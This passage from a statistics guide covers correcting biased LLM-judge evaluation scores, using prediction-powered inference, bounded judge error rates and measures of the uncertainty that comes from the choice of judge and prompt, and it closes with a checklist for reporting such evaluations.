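Two of the corrected rates are negative, which is impossible. The judge overstated the mirage rate by less than 1 point for one version and by about 35 points for another, so a shared correction is too large for some versions and too small for others.

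The errors also change some of the conclusions. Training only on matching raised the mirage rate from 45 to 70 percent in the judge's scores, but in the human labels it had little effect or lowered the rate slightly. Ahmed and colleagues write in their main text that the human labels preserve the ranking of the five versions, but the figures in their appendix show three changing places. The two best versions keep their positions, so the main finding, that training the model to decline reduces mirages, still holds.

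Each version needs its own labels, and 84 per version was a small sample. For the version in the last row, the 95 percent interval for the human rate runs from 11 to 34 percent. An evaluator comparing many systems could use most of the labelling budget on those with similar scores, where a small difference in error rates is enough to change the ranking.

### Combining human labels with automatic scores

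Prediction-powered inference uses the automatic scores and the human labels together. The evaluator averages the pipeline's scores over all outputs, then adds the average difference between human and automatic scores in a labelled sample:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

Here *f* is the pipeline's score for an output and *y* is the human label. Suppose the pipeline passes 59 percent of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 100 of them, people pass 73 and the pipeline passes 61. Adding the 12-point difference to 59 percent gives an estimate of 71 percent. This is lower than the 73 percent from the human labels alone because the pipeline passed 61 percent of the sample but only 59 percent of all outputs, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average.

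This method doesn't need estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it also works with scores on a scale. It requires a random sample of the same outputs, or a sample that the evaluator can weight to represent them. A later version, PPI++, gives the pipeline's scores less weight when they are unreliable. The table compares the methods for system A, whose true rate is 70 percent, with 10,000 automatic scores and 100 human labels.

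| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Pipeline alone | 0.5 points, but 11 points too low on average |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.4 points |
| Human labels alone | 4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.0 points |
| The same, with the pipeline's weight reduced to 0.6 | 3.5 points |

Combining the pipeline with human labels gives a modest improvement over using the labels alone. With the reduced weight, 100 labels with the pipeline are about as useful as 173 without it. A more accurate pipeline would increase the improvement.

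#### Limits on the judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to use a small human-labelled sample. The method jointly estimates the system's true failure rate, the share of real failures that the judge catches, and the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, by finding the values that make all the observed data most probable. The labelled outputs provide evidence about all three quantities, while the unlabelled ones show only how often the judge flags outputs overall. That rate depends on the three quantities through the same equation that the Rogan–Gladen correction solves.

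With few labels, such an estimate can produce implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict each error rate to a range based on the labelled sample. If the judge caught 40 of 50 failures that people had marked, they would limit its catch rate to between about 0.72 and 0.85. If it caught 400 of 500, the range would narrow to about 0.78 to 0.82.

These are 75 percent intervals, so each has roughly a one in four chance of excluding the true value. This biases the result, which Shen and colleagues accept in return for less random variation. In their experiments, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that first groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 percent compared with the strongest alternative. Because the errors are squared, a 30 percent reduction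 makes the typical error about 16 percent smaller. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

### Uncertainty from the choice of judge and prompt

The calculations so far treat the pipeline as fixed, but another judge or a reworded prompt could have produced a different score. The usual standard error leaves out this variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes a method called total evaluation error to measure it. In a small pilot, several judges score the same items with several prompts. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the items, the judges, the prompts and their combinations.

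In simplified form, the squared standard error of an average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}$$

for *N* items, *M* judges and *V* prompts. More items shrink only the first term. Suppose half of the outputs pass, and changing the judge typically shifts the pass rate by 3 points. With one judge and 100 items, the usual standard error is 5.0 points and the full one is 5.8. With 10,000 items, the usual figure falls to 0.5 points, but the full one is still 3.0. The evaluator now has a very precise estimate of what one judge thinks.

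Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small in two applications, one on the safety of model responses and one on political ideology. In a simulation with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, 95 percent intervals contained the target only 78 percent of the time with 2,000 comparisons, a lower rate than with 100.

The pilot also shows where to spend money. In the safety application, differences between the three judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording on its own accounted for less than half a percent. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and repeating every call eight times raised the cost to 120 times the original but reduced the error by only a further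 5 percent.

Messing's experiments did not include a separate describer. An evaluator could extend the method by also varying the describer and its prompt in the pilot, since a different describer could shift the average score, just as a different judge can.

Total evaluation error measures how consistent scores are, not whether they are correct. In the Arena simulation, for instance, the target was the average across all judges and prompts, not the human votes. The model also doesn't account for a judge favouring some systems over others, the kind of error that reverses rankings. Evaluators still need human labels for each system to detect it.

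### What these methods cannot repair

Corrections apply to averages. If correction raises the pass rate from 59 to 70 percent, the evaluator knows that the pipeline failed too many good images but not which ones. The correction therefore doesn't help a developer who uses the verdicts to select training images.

The Rogan–Gladen formula is also undefined when the pipeline carries no information, because it divides by the pipeline's discrimination, which is then zero. Prediction-powered inference still gives an estimate, but all the information in it comes from the human labels.

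All of the corrections fail when the outputs change in ways that the labelled sample doesn't cover. Suppose an evaluator tests the earlier chain, which missed most extra legs, only on images with missing objects. The evaluator would find no errors and make no correction. If the next version of the generator drew extra legs instead, its scores would be far too high. Li and colleagues recommend regularly rerunning a fixed set of cases with known answers and investigating any deviation of more than 5 percent. This can detect a change in the judge, but detecting a change in the generator's mistakes requires new labels from current outputs.

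Errors in the human labels are even harder to detect. If annotators look at small thumbnails and miss the extra legs, their labels will match the pipeline's output, and every method in this section will count the shared mistake as correct. The same can happen when a model suggests the labels and people only approve them.

Annotators should therefore judge the full original output, without seeing the description or the verdict, and answer specific questions about the faults that matter. The evaluator can also include items with known answers to measure how often annotators miss faults. Chandra and colleagues did a simple version of this with eight test items and excluded 2 of their 15 listeners for getting too many wrong.

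### What to report

Readers can judge a describe-then-score evaluation only if they can see how each stage worked and how well people agreed with the result. A minimum report would contain the following:

- The exact versions of the describer and the scorer, the dates of use, and settings such as temperature and random seed.
- The full prompts for both stages, including whether the describer received the user's request, and the rules for ties and unreadable answers.
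- The descriptions themselves, stored with the original outputs and the verdicts, so that other people can trace an error to its stage or test a new scorer.
- Baseline scores for a generic description, for descriptions swapped between outputs, and for the best simple rule that ignores the description.
- The size of the human sample without duplicates, how the evaluator chose it, what the annotators saw, and how often they agreed with each other.
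- Sensitivity and specificity for each system and, where the sample allows, for each important type of fault.
- The scores before and after any correction, with intervals that reflect the size of the human sample and the variation between describers, judges and prompts.
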